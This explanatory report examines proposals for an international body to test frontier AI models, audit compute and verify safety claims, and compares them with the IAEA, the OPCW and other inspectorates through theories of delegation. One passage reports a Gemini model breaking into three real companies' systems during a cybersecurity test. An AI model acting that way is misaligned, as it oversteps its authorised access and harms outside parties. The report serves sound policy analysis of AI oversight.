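# International bodies for testing and verifying frontier AI: design, delegation and the limits set by state sovereignty

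## What would an international body for testing frontier AI do?

An international body for testing frontier AI would take on a few technical jobs for governments, which could include testing the most capable AI models, auditing the computing power behind them, or checking whether developers' safety claims are true. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set keeps changing. Nobody has set up such a body yet. On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway asked other governments to consider one in a short statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

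The official text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three demands. Its signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

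"Explore" commits a government to very little, and "enable verification" could cover anything from publishing a test protocol to sending inspectors into a data centre. The Swiss outlet cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* goes further than the English text, describing an institution that sets binding standards and carries out checks itself. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) is more careful, noting that the statement binds nobody, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. Støre was slightly more specific. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), he compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons.

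The official page lists 22 names: leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries (both the president and the prime minister for Finland) and Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also reports.

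Press accounts can be wrong about who signed. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* calls Singapore the only Asian signatory, but Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are also on the list. France is not on the list, but is easy to add by mistake because President Emmanuel Macron hosted a follow-up meeting in November that produced a separate document, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The September text remains open to new endorsements, so later lists may be longer than the launch-day list.

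### Testing models, auditing compute, checking claims

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Verification means checking that a declaration or commitment is true, by means the other side cannot easily falsify. If a developer submits a weaker model than the one it plans to sell, evaluators may measure that model accurately without verifying anything about the product.

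Testing a model means watching how it behaves on set tasks. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), participants at the Paris meeting most want tests to cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control over AI systems. Evaluators need at least an account through which they can put questions to the model. To test for dangerous capabilities, they will often want more access, such as a copy that runs without the filters that block harmful requests, because those filters can hide what the underlying model can do. They also need specialists and time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, complains in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that assessing models keeps getting harder because they have become so advanced.

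A test score means little without the conditions of the test. "The model completed 12 of 40 simulated break-ins" (an invented figure) is hard to use unless the reader knows which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and how hard the testers tried to bring out its best performance. Although a success shows that the capability exists, a failure may only show that the testers did not find the right approach.

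Auditing compute is closer to bookkeeping. Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running a model, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule or an inspection applies. The auditor looks at chips and records, and the basic sum is:

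compute available = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in real use × seconds

A hypothetical data centre with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, could perform about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if the chips ran at 40% of that speed. If the owner has declared training runs that add up to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the auditor has 2.9 × 10^25 left to explain. The owner may have used that computation to serve customers. But if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, it would also be enough for two undeclared training runs that each exceeded the threshold.

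To do this calculation, the auditor needs a chip inventory, electricity and usage records, and probably site visits to confirm the chips' locations. The auditor can then report total computing capacity, declared use and any unexplained remainder, but not whether a model is dangerous. This is one reason the Call's phrase "capability thresholds" matters. An auditor can in principle measure progress towards a compute threshold during training, but finding out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold requires an evaluation, and therefore a model that already exists in some form.

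The remaining job is checking safety claims, which are statements by a developer or state that a model lacks a dangerous capability or is adequately safeguarded. The inspector examines both the claim and the evidence for it. The developers who signed in Paris promised, as ABC Color reported, to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, to build mechanisms for interrupting their operation, and to strengthen internal oversight. If a developer claimed that its shutdown mechanism works, an inspector would ask to see it work. Checking such claims requires documents, logs, staff to question, the right to repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, and a written standard to judge against. The inspector then finds that the developer complies, that it does not, or that the evidence is insufficient to decide.

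The written standard is probably the hardest of these to supply, because governments have not agreed what "adequately safeguarded" means. It is easier to write a standard for narrow physical claims. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents. Their open letter, described in a Reuters report carried by CNA, also asks developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first. An on-site inspector can largely establish whether a test machine has a network connection, but whether the model on it would behave safely once connected is a far more open question.

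Checking developers' safety claims also depends on the other two jobs, evaluating models and auditing compute. The body would need an evaluation to check a claim that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, and a compute audit to check a claim that a developer has trained nothing above the threshold. If it could only read developers' paperwork, it would have to take both claims on trust.

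### What each task costs a state

Delegation is a state's grant of authority to an international body to act or decide on a defined matter. The sovereignty cost is what the state gives up in the process: control over its own decisions, its territory or its secrets. Governments can hold that cost down with a narrow mandate, which limits the body to a few listed technical tasks and gives it no general power to make rules. (Political scientists disagree about whether narrow mandates stay narrow.)

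How much sovereignty a state gives up depends more on the terms of a task than on the task itself. For example, a developer may ask for its model to be tested, or a foreign inspector may require the test. The table lists five tasks, roughly in order from the least loss of sovereignty to the most.

| Task | What the state allows | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | The body writes test methods that anyone may use | Almost nothing |
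| Testing on request | The body tests a model that a developer or government submits | Some secrecy, at a moment of the host's choosing |
| Routine inspection | Inspectors visit declared sites or examine declared models on an agreed schedule | Control over timing, and the option of staying silent |
| Inspection on demand | Inspectors name a site or model, and the state must open it | The power to keep a place closed, including a military one |
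| Power to block a release | The body decides whether a developer may release a model | The decision itself |

Governments have already agreed to some of the easier items. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, they agreed to link their national AI safety institutes in a network that would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, as the UK government announced at the time. In Paris, the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Such promises are easy to make partly because nobody can enforce them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he objects to nothing in the Paris text but expects it to fail without regulators to follow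 it up.

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, proposes roughly this kind of testing on request in a commentary for the news site PassBlue. The UN would assemble a small evaluation unit from assets it already owns, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite developers to extend to it the voluntary agreements they already honour in London and Washington. Developers could refuse, but he argues that they would have commercial reasons to agree. A test result from a body trusted worldwide would be a credential they could use in every market, and it might spare them a different deal with each country.

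The power to block a release already exists at the national level. Accascina recounts that an export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model away from all its users, and that two weeks later the US Department of Commerce restored access for about a hundred institutions, all of them American. By his account, the White House made both decisions. A government that uses this power itself seems unlikely to hand it to an international body, and the Call's signatories do not ask for that. They do ask for mandatory testing before deployment, but if nobody can stop the release of a model that does badly, the obligation is only to run the test.

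Compute audits are poorly suited to a body that can inspect only by invitation. An audit of one data centre reveals nothing about the others, and a state with something to hide would invite the auditor to a compliant one. Audits become informative only when they cover all the large sites, which requires at least routine inspection and probably some way to follow up suspicions about undeclared sites. A single model evaluation, by contrast, is useful even if no others take place.

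The ordering is also rough because what the inspectors examine matters as much as how they get access. A state might give up more sovereignty by allowing a deep test, on request, of a model its armed forces also use than by accepting a yearly count of chips. The same task also affects some states much more than others. Routine inspection of frontier developers would require little of Moldova or Kenya, which have no such developers, and a great deal of the United States and China, where frontier development is concentrated. For most of the governments on the list, signing the Call is therefore weak evidence of how much they would delegate if the inspectors were coming to them.

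### Is a national institute enough?

The British and American governments already test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, Britain through its AI Security Institute and the United States through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The first argument for an international body is that models spread beyond the country that tested them. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need cooperation. Harm can cross a border even before a model goes on sale, because an accident during testing can affect systems in other countries. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's admission in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, using guessed credentials and information it found online.

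Few states can check frontier models for themselves. Accascina counts two countries with some assurance from pre-release testing and 191 without it. Even Britain, which has the expertise, can test American models early only if the US government allows it. According to the report in CNA, the Trump administration had been blocking American developers from giving the British institute early access, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026.

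Another argument for an international body is that rivals distrust each other's tests. If an American institute announced that an American model was safe, officials in Beijing would have good reason to wonder what it had left out, and officials in Washington would treat a Chinese institute's report the same way. A joint body could in principle produce a result that both accept, but only if both countries give it access. The argument from distrust is therefore strongest where agreement is hardest to get. Accascina concedes that neither country seems eager to open its laboratories, but argues that agreement between Washington and Moscow looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. This is encouraging, but it is only one precedent.

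Virkkunen, by contrast, told Reuters on 9 October 2026 that the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, is sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. Although the EU is a group of states, its Commission acts here as a domestic regulator, with a law and a market to defend. It can also reach firms well outside Europe, in a way no UN body can. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission has sent safety questions to about ten firms with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, and has given them guidance on how an external evaluation should run.

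Some campaigners agree with her about priorities, but not about how well things are going. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, objects in the cash.ch report that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He thinks the EU and the US government could hold the leading developers to account now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison terms or fines in the billions for those responsible.

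This is a serious objection to waiting for a treaty, but a weaker one to having an international body at all. Legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend to incidents during testing, as Soares reports. A regulator whose leverage comes from its market also has less leverage over a model that the developer has not yet tried to sell there. Von der Leyen, who leads the Commission in which Virkkunen serves, signed the Call. The two positions are compatible if they address different questions. A domestic regulator can decide whether a company may sell a model in its territory, but it has no right to enter another state's data centre to check whether that state has kept its promises. So far, states have made each other very few promises about frontier AI that an inspector could check.

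## Why do states hand technical tasks to international bodies?

Governments already leave much technical work to international bodies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, collects statistics on its members' payments so that members don't have to gather them from each other. Political scientists have argued since the 1940s about why governments agree to such arrangements and whether a narrow mandate stays narrow. They based their theories on coal, trade, labour standards and arms control, so applying them to frontier AI requires some inference.

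### From one task to the next

Functionalism is the theory that international cooperation grows from shared technical needs, and that each task should have its own international body. David Mitrany set it out in *A Working Peace System* (1943). *The International Thought of David Mitrany* (Rosenboim, 2013) recounts that by the late 1930s many scholars had watched the League of Nations struggle and wanted a new approach to world politics.

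Mitrany thought that plans for a world federation would fail because they required governments to surrender sovereignty all at once, before anyone had seen a benefit. Running a railway network or a disease-control service together requires much less of them. Under the principle that "form follows function", each body gets only the members and powers that its task requires. Railways need a continental body because the tracks stop at the sea, while aviation and broadcasting need one that covers the world. Governments therefore transfer authority one task at a time, without having to agree on who is finally sovereign. As the shared services multiply, people come to depend on them, and Mitrany expected war between the participants to become steadily less attractive.

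By this reasoning, frontier AI does not need a general charter. Every state could join a body that publishes test methods, but one that counts chips might need only the few states with very large data centres as members.

The weak step in this argument is the assumption that technical work can be kept separate from politics. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment of Mitrany, finds his book still topical but faults him for implying that experts can settle political conflicts by debate. Evaluators from two countries might agree on how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but their governments could still disagree about whether that result should keep the model off the market.

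Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, kept the idea that cooperation grows task by task, but he expected self-interest to drive it. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. He defined integration as a process in which political actors "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre" (quoted in Niemann and Schmitter, 2009). His theory, which became known as neofunctionalism, centrally claims that cooperation on one task creates pressure to cooperate on connected tasks, an effect called spillover.

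Spillover begins when governments pool one sector and find that they cannot run it well in isolation. A common market in coal, for instance, does not work properly if each country's railways charge more for carrying foreign coal. Companies and trade unions start lobbying the new central body because it now makes decisions that affect them, and some want it to do more. Its officials have their own reasons to propose new tasks and to broker the deals that make expansion possible. Governments then have to choose between extending the arrangement and putting up with one that works badly. In 1957 the same six countries agreed to create a general common market and an atomic energy community.

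*Beyond the Nation-State* (Haas, 1964) studied a global body, the International Labour Organization. Haas rejected Mitrany's separation of technical work from politics, arguing that expert programmes expand when powerful groups see a benefit to themselves. The case gave functionalism only modest support, because the organisation had gained little authority over its members. It is relevant to AI because a proposed testing body would resemble a global agency with very different members more than a group of six neighbouring countries with similar economies.

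Even in Europe, spillover stalled. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the Community's meetings for about seven months in a dispute over its budget powers and majority voting. Haas conceded that he had underestimated what a determined national leader could do, and by the mid-1970s he was calling his own theory "obsolescent", according to a sympathetic essay on E-International Relations. Ben Rosamond, in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, thinks later critics have been unfair to Haas by reading his dynamic theory as a static one. European governments eventually resumed handing over powers, including control of their currencies. Spillover therefore seems to put real pressure on governments, though they can resist it for decades.

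### What better information is worth

Regime theory assumes less than Mitrany or Haas did, since it does not need anyone's loyalties to change. *Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and procedures on which states' expectations converge in some area. For frontier AI, a principle might be that dangerous models threaten people in every country, and a norm that states should have such models tested. A rule could require testing to start a set number of days before release, and a procedure would determine how members change that number. Krasner also sorts scholars into those who think regimes achieve little, those who see them everywhere in international life, and those who think they matter only under certain conditions.

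The best-known account of those conditions is Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), which borrows an example from the economics of used cars. Sellers know which cars are defective and buyers do not, so buyers offer less for all of them. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and trades that would have benefited both sides never happen. Governments have the same problem with promises. A state that intends to limit its AI training cannot easily show that it differs from one that intends to cheat, so other states discount both promises.

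Keohane argues that regimes help governments in two main ways. They lower transaction costs (the effort of reaching and running agreements) by providing a standing forum, so governments need not renegotiate the basics each time. They also improve information by setting standards that governments can use to judge each other's conduct, and sometimes by supplying a secretariat that gives all members the same facts. Neither function requires coercion, and *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) compares regimes to contracts between parties who expect to keep dealing with each other, rather than to weak world governments. If a member breaks the rules, the other members have to impose any penalty themselves.

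The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows why information alone can be enough. Suppose states A and B each promise not to train any model above a compute threshold. Their yearly payoffs, in invented units with A's first, are:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two states play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. If they play every year, future payoffs give them a reason to comply. Suppose each state values a payoff next year at 0.8 times the same payoff this year (its discount factor), that only monitoring can detect cheating, and that if cheating is detected, both states permanently abandon the agreement from the following year.

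A state that cheats gains 2 this year (5 − 3). If caught, it loses 2 a year from next year onwards (3 − 1), and the present value of that loss is:

2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 8

If a state that cheats is caught with probability *p*, its expected loss is 8*p*. It gains from cheating whenever 8*p* is less than 2, or *p* is below 25%. If each state relies on its own intelligence service and would catch the other 10% of the time, the expected loss is 0.8, so both cheat. If a shared inspectorate raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss becomes 4 and both comply. Both states are then three times better off, without the inspectorate having punished anyone.

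Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), measure how hard an agreement is to enforce by the minimum discount factor that would sustain cooperation. With the payoffs above, that minimum is 1 / (1 + *p*). At a 10% chance of detection, states must value next year's payoffs at least 0.91 times as much as this year's. At a 50% chance, 0.67 is enough, so better monitoring lets less patient governments cooperate.

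The example also shows the limits of this argument. Suppose inspectors wrongly report cheating in 5% of the years in which both states comply. The agreement then collapses after about 20 years on average, even if neither state ever cheats. Because this makes the agreement less valuable to both states, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 25% to 35%. A larger gain from cheating weakens deterrence more. If cheating were worth 11 instead of 5, say because one secret training run could give a decisive military lead, even certain detection would only just deter it. Above 11, inspections could not sustain the agreement without a heavier penalty.

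The table also assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race. In their review of theories of regimes, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger distinguish explanations based on interests, power and knowledge. Knowledge matters here because a government that does not believe frontier models are dangerous may see nothing to gain from restraint. The table would then not describe that government's preferences, and the government would see no need for monitoring.

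Keohane acknowledges limits to his theory. He warns that observers tend to infer why an institution exists from what it is good for, when it may have arisen for other reasons, and that useful institutions can fail to appear. A convincing case that the world needs an AI inspectorate is therefore only weak evidence that it will get one. Evidence on the effects of regimes was also limited in 1987, when Haggard and Simmons surveyed the field and noted that few studies had asked whether regimes influence states independently.

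### Independence against control

Keohane explains why states might want better information, but they could exchange it directly without an international body. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in "Why States Act through Formal International Organizations" (1998) that states use such bodies because they are centralised and independent. A centralised body has a permanent staff and structure, so it can do jobs that would be slow and expensive for each pair of states to arrange separately. An independent body can act with some autonomy within set limits, which makes it useful as a neutral party between governments that distrust each other's tests.

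Koremenos and colleagues treat the design features of international institutions as choices that states make to solve particular problems. They compare institutions by membership, range of issues, centralisation, control over decisions, and flexibility when circumstances change. Centralisation and control usually vary separately, so a state can let a central office collect information without giving up its vote on what happens next. They describe information collection as the least intrusive form of centralisation. In their view, states rarely allow international institutions to become significant autonomous actors, but fight over how they are designed because the design affects outcomes.

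The kind of institution states need depends on the problem they face. If they only need to agree on a common technical standard, they may argue over which one to adopt, but they have little reason to depart from it afterwards. If they agree to limit something each would privately like to do, each is still tempted to cheat. Arthur Stein drew this distinction, according to the literature survey in Koremenos's 2009 working paper, and concluded that only the second situation calls for formal institutions to detect cheating. A shared format for reporting test results looks like the first kind of problem, and a cap on training compute looks like the second.

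Standards can still cause conflict. The same survey describes James Fearon's argument that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason both to keep it and to hold out for better terms at the start. If the chosen test methods will govern market access for ten years, a government whose developers score badly on them has reason to object before they are adopted.

Principal-agent theory, which political scientists took from economics, explains how states keep control of a body once they have created it. The states are the principals and the body is their agent. The agent usually knows more about its work than the states do, and may use its discretion for purposes they did not intend. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins et al., 2006) describes the usual defences: detailed rules, reporting duties, screening of staff, checks by other bodies, and sanctions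 such as budget cuts. A government wary of AI inspectors could list the models they may examine, require its approval for each inspector, and make the inspectors' funding subject to a yearly vote.

Each of these defences weakens the independence that made the body worth having. If Washington could remove an evaluator or cut the budget after an unwelcome finding, Beijing would have reason to doubt every favourable finding about an American model. Washington would have the same reason to doubt findings about Chinese models if Beijing had that control. It therefore seems unlikely that a state can keep much control over the body and still have its rivals believe the findings. One partial solution is to divide control so that no single state can suppress a result, but each state would then have to accept findings it cannot stop.

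### Why security is harder

Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, objected to Haas's theory in "Obstinate or Obsolete?" (1966), soon after France's dispute with the Community. He separated economic and welfare questions from what he called high politics, the questions on which a state's survival, security and standing depend. He argued that governments will pool authority over economic and welfare questions because they can make up losses in one place elsewhere. In high politics they prefer to rely on themselves, even if that leaves them worse off, because they cannot know in advance where a shared process will take them. If Hoffmann is right, we could infer little from success in testing commercial chatbots about whether governments will admit inspectors to models that matter to their armed forces.

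Robert Jervis thought that states can cooperate on security, but only under unusual conditions. In "Security Regimes" (1982), he argued that the great powers must want a more regulated world than the one they have, and must believe that the others want it too. None can believe that expanding would make it safer, and all must see war and pursuing security alone as costly. His best example was the Concert of Europe, an arrangement among the great powers after the Napoleonic Wars, which worked well for less than a decade.

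Jervis gives several reasons why the dilemma above is harsher for security than for trade. A mistake can be fatal, so states are less able to wait and see whether a partner cheats. Defensive preparations often look like offensive ones. It is also hard to find out what other states are doing, and inspection, which would help, can itself expose a state to attack. Jervis's conditions might hold for AI, because governments could come to see an unrestrained race as dangerous to all of them. But the condition about mutual belief is demanding, because each government would have to believe that its rival wants restraint for itself as well as for others.

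Joseph Grieco's objection does not depend on cheating at all. In "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988), he argues that states worry about how much their partners gain, since a partner may later become an enemy. He writes a state's utility as:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how much the state minds a gap between them. Suppose a joint testing body would give state A a payoff of 3 and state B a payoff of 4, while without it each would get 1. A's utility is 3 − *k* if it joins and 1 if it stays out, so it refuses whenever *k* is greater than 2, even though joining would triple its own payoff and even if it is certain that B will keep every promise. More accurate inspections would not change A's decision, but a more equal division of the gains could, as could a relationship with B in which the gap matters less.

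The trade-off between transparency and security applies strongly to AI. If inspectors examine laboratories in both a leading state and one that is behind, the state that is behind probably learns more from anything that leaks. The leading state might therefore oppose inspection even if it is complying with the rules. Military use of the same models makes the trade-off worse.

There are two good replies to Grieco. Snidal (1991) argues that relative gains matter much less to states when many of them are involved, because a loss to one rival may be offset by gains against several others. Keohane and Martin (1995), answering a similar realist attack, argue that institutions can also ease the concern by showing states how the gains are being divided. The first reply is weaker for frontier AI than for trade, because development is concentrated in two countries that watch each other closely. The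 second works best when the gains are easy to count, as with a tariff cut. Nobody has a reliable way to value what an engineer learns from reading a rival's test report.

### What governments put in their treaties

A random sample of treaties tests these theories better than chosen examples, because it is easy to find a treaty that suits any of them. Barbara Koremenos, a co-author of the 2001 design theory, drew 234 agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team coded the problem each agreement was meant to solve and another coded its design, so that neither could fit its answers to the theory.

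Monitoring is common but far from universal. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos reports at the outset that just over half of the agreements have monitoring provisions, and her chapter on monitoring puts the figure at 60%. The share that gives an international organisation a part in monitoring varies widely:

| Type of agreement | Share with a monitoring role for an international organisation |
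|---|---|
| Disarmament | 63% |
| Other security agreements | Less than 25% |
| Human rights | 63% (existing organisations only) |
| Economics | 10% (existing organisations only) |

Disarmament agreements are also the most likely to require some kind of monitoring, at 89%. This fits poorly with a simple reading of Hoffmann, in which states should delegate least where their survival is most at stake. Koremenos offers a better explanation, that states create monitoring systems when they are seriously unsure what their partners are doing. Whether they bring in a third party or rely on self-reporting also depends on how strongly each is tempted to cheat. Disarmament treaties tend to involve both problems, unlike many other security agreements.

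All 234 agreements entered into force, so the sample excludes disarmament treaties that failed because states would not accept inspectors. The high figure may therefore mean that states accept monitoring when they disarm, or that they disarm only when they can accept monitoring. The disarmament group is also a small part of the sample, and as few as 19 agreements could produce both the 63% and the 89%. Finally, a clause that gives an organisation a role is weak evidence of what its inspectors will see.

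Rivals can also inspect each other without an international body. American officials inspected Russian nuclear bases themselves under an arms reduction treaty until it expired in December 2009, and a new treaty restored their access more than a year later. Koremenos's data led her to correct one of the ideas in the 2001 theory, because she found that a central body is not always the solution to uncertainty about a partner's behaviour. If the United States and China ever wanted to check each other's AI training, they might send their own inspectors and leave other governments to decide whether to trust the results.

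States also protect themselves through the terms of their agreements. In the same data, about 96% of agreements contain some form of flexibility, and the typical agreement has an end date and a withdrawal clause. Where some members are much more powerful than others, unequal monitoring and punishment are common, but weighted voting is not. Formal punishments appear in almost half of the economic and human rights agreements, but much less often in security agreements.

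The legal scholar Andrew Guzman finds it puzzling that states leave monitoring or dispute settlement out of their agreements, since this makes their promises less believable. States that do so do not always expect the promises to fail. Koremenos (2011) argues that a treaty can do without a formal punishment clause when the situation does not call for one, or when enforcement can happen outside the treaty.

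### Five predictions for frontier AI

None of these scholars made predictions about frontier AI, but their arguments imply several testable ones. The theories largely agree on the first three and disagree on the last two.

1. **Governments will share methods and information before they accept compulsory inspection, and will accept inspection before they let an international body block a release.** Mitrany would expect this because the early tasks are easier to separate from politics, and the design theorists because they demand less control. It would be wrong if the leading states gave a body power over releases while they still could not agree on how to report a test.

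2. **States without frontier developers will be the most enthusiastic members, and the states with the most advanced developers will join late or on special terms.** Keohane describes this pattern in shared research, where weak states have much to gain and little to give, while the enterprise fails without the strong ones. The absence of the United States and China from the September 2026 Call fits, although those two governments had other possible reasons not to sign. Koremenos's findings suggest that any special terms would more likely concern who gets inspected than how many votes each state has. Early membership by both countries, on the same terms as everyone else, would count against this prediction.

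3. **If states agree to limit frontier AI in a way that each is tempted to evade, the agreement will include monitoring, but its inspectors will report violations and leave punishment to governments.** The prediction does not say that such a limit is likely. It would fail if states adopted a serious cap on training with no means of checking it, or if they gave the inspectorate power to impose sanctions itself.

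4. **Neofunctionalists should expect a testing body to acquire new tasks, while Hoffmann and the principal-agent theorists should expect governments to stop it at military models.** A body that tests for cyberattack skills may soon want incident reports, and then compute records to check whether developers are submitting their largest models. Developers might support this if one certificate replaced several national tests. But governments can write a closed list of tasks, refuse the extra money, or exclude defence work from the start. Growth in commercial testing alone would not decide the matter, since both sides can accept it. The informative case would be a body that started with commercial models and later gained access to military ones.

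5. **On Keohane's account, cheaper and more accurate verification should bring more delegation, whereas on Grieco's it may change very little.** The dilemma above shows how a higher chance of detection can turn mutual cheating into compliance. It does not help if a state fears that its rival will learn more from the inspection, or if the prize for cheating is too large. Suppose engineers developed a reliable compute audit that revealed no other secrets and the leading states still refused it. That would suggest that information was not the main obstacle, and would favour Grieco or Jervis.

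Research on AI offers some early support for distinguishing between tasks in this way. "In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares areas of safety research by how far cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create openings for harm. It concludes that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to pursue together. This is consistent with the first prediction, but governments may disagree about which joint research is safe. The conclusion also leaves open whether they would let anyone use the resulting tools on their own models, which is the question on which Keohane and Grieco disagree.

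## How have inspection bodies in other fields worked under sovereignty?

Governments have tried to hand inspection to international bodies in nuclear energy, chemicals, nuclear testing, aviation and biology. The first four attempts produced working organisations, while the one in biology collapsed in 2001 after more than six years of negotiation. These attempts are the closest thing to a test of the predictions above, because each required states to settle what inspectors could see and who would act on a finding.

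The IAEA, which Støre had in mind, is the oldest of the weapons inspectorates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also takes it as a model. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, monitors the world for nuclear explosions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, audits how well governments supervise aviation. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ and toxin weapons but has no inspectors, and an attempt to add inspections through a protocol failed.

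| | Task delegated | What states kept | Inspectors' access | Who acts on a finding | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IAEA** | Account for nuclear material and look for undeclared material | The choice to accept stronger inspections; a veto over individual inspectors | Declared sites routinely; other places at short notice if the state has accepted the Additional Protocol | The agency's Board, which can report a state to the UN Security Council | Missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991; no access to Iran's bombed sites since June 2025 |
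| **OPCW** | Check declarations and the destruction of weapons; since 2018, identify who used them | Control over what inspectors see inside a site | Declared sites routinely; any site after a challenge | Member states, which can suspend a member's rights or go to the Security Council | Verified the destruction of all declared stocks; Syria's declaration was incomplete; no known challenge inspection |
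| **CTBTO** | Detect nuclear explosions | The judgement that an event was a nuclear test | Sensors around the world; site inspections only once the treaty is in force | Each government for itself | Detected all six tests that North Korea announced |
| **ICAO** | Audit governments' oversight of aviation safety | Licensing, enforcement and the right to depart from a standard | Audits on dates agreed with the state | Other governments, which can restrict flights | Has audited nearly every member and publishes the scores |
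| **Biological weapons protocol** | Check declarations and investigate suspected breaches | Much of the control over what visitors would see | Visits to declared sites; investigations on request | Member states, through a new council | The United States rejected it in 2001 |

### Nuclear material

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the IAEA uses to check whether nuclear material or equipment is being diverted to weapons. In the agency's early years, they covered only the items specified in a particular agreement. If a country bought a reactor on condition that it be used peacefully, the IAEA inspected that reactor and its fuel, but had no right to inspect a second reactor that the country had built without help. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this kind.

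The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The model for these comprehensive agreements, INFCIRC/153, dates from 1971. It covers the whole country, but on routine inspections the inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. The state can object to individual inspectors, the agency must protect commercial secrets, and a clause lets the state withdraw material from safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine reactors. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept safeguards, though each has volunteered some civilian sites. Under the second prediction, leading AI states would get similar special treatment.

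The IAEA's basic method is to keep accounts of nuclear material. It measures the material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enriching uranium means raising the share of this isotope.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
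| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that this was enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

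At the end of each accounting period the operator takes stock, and inspectors check the result:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

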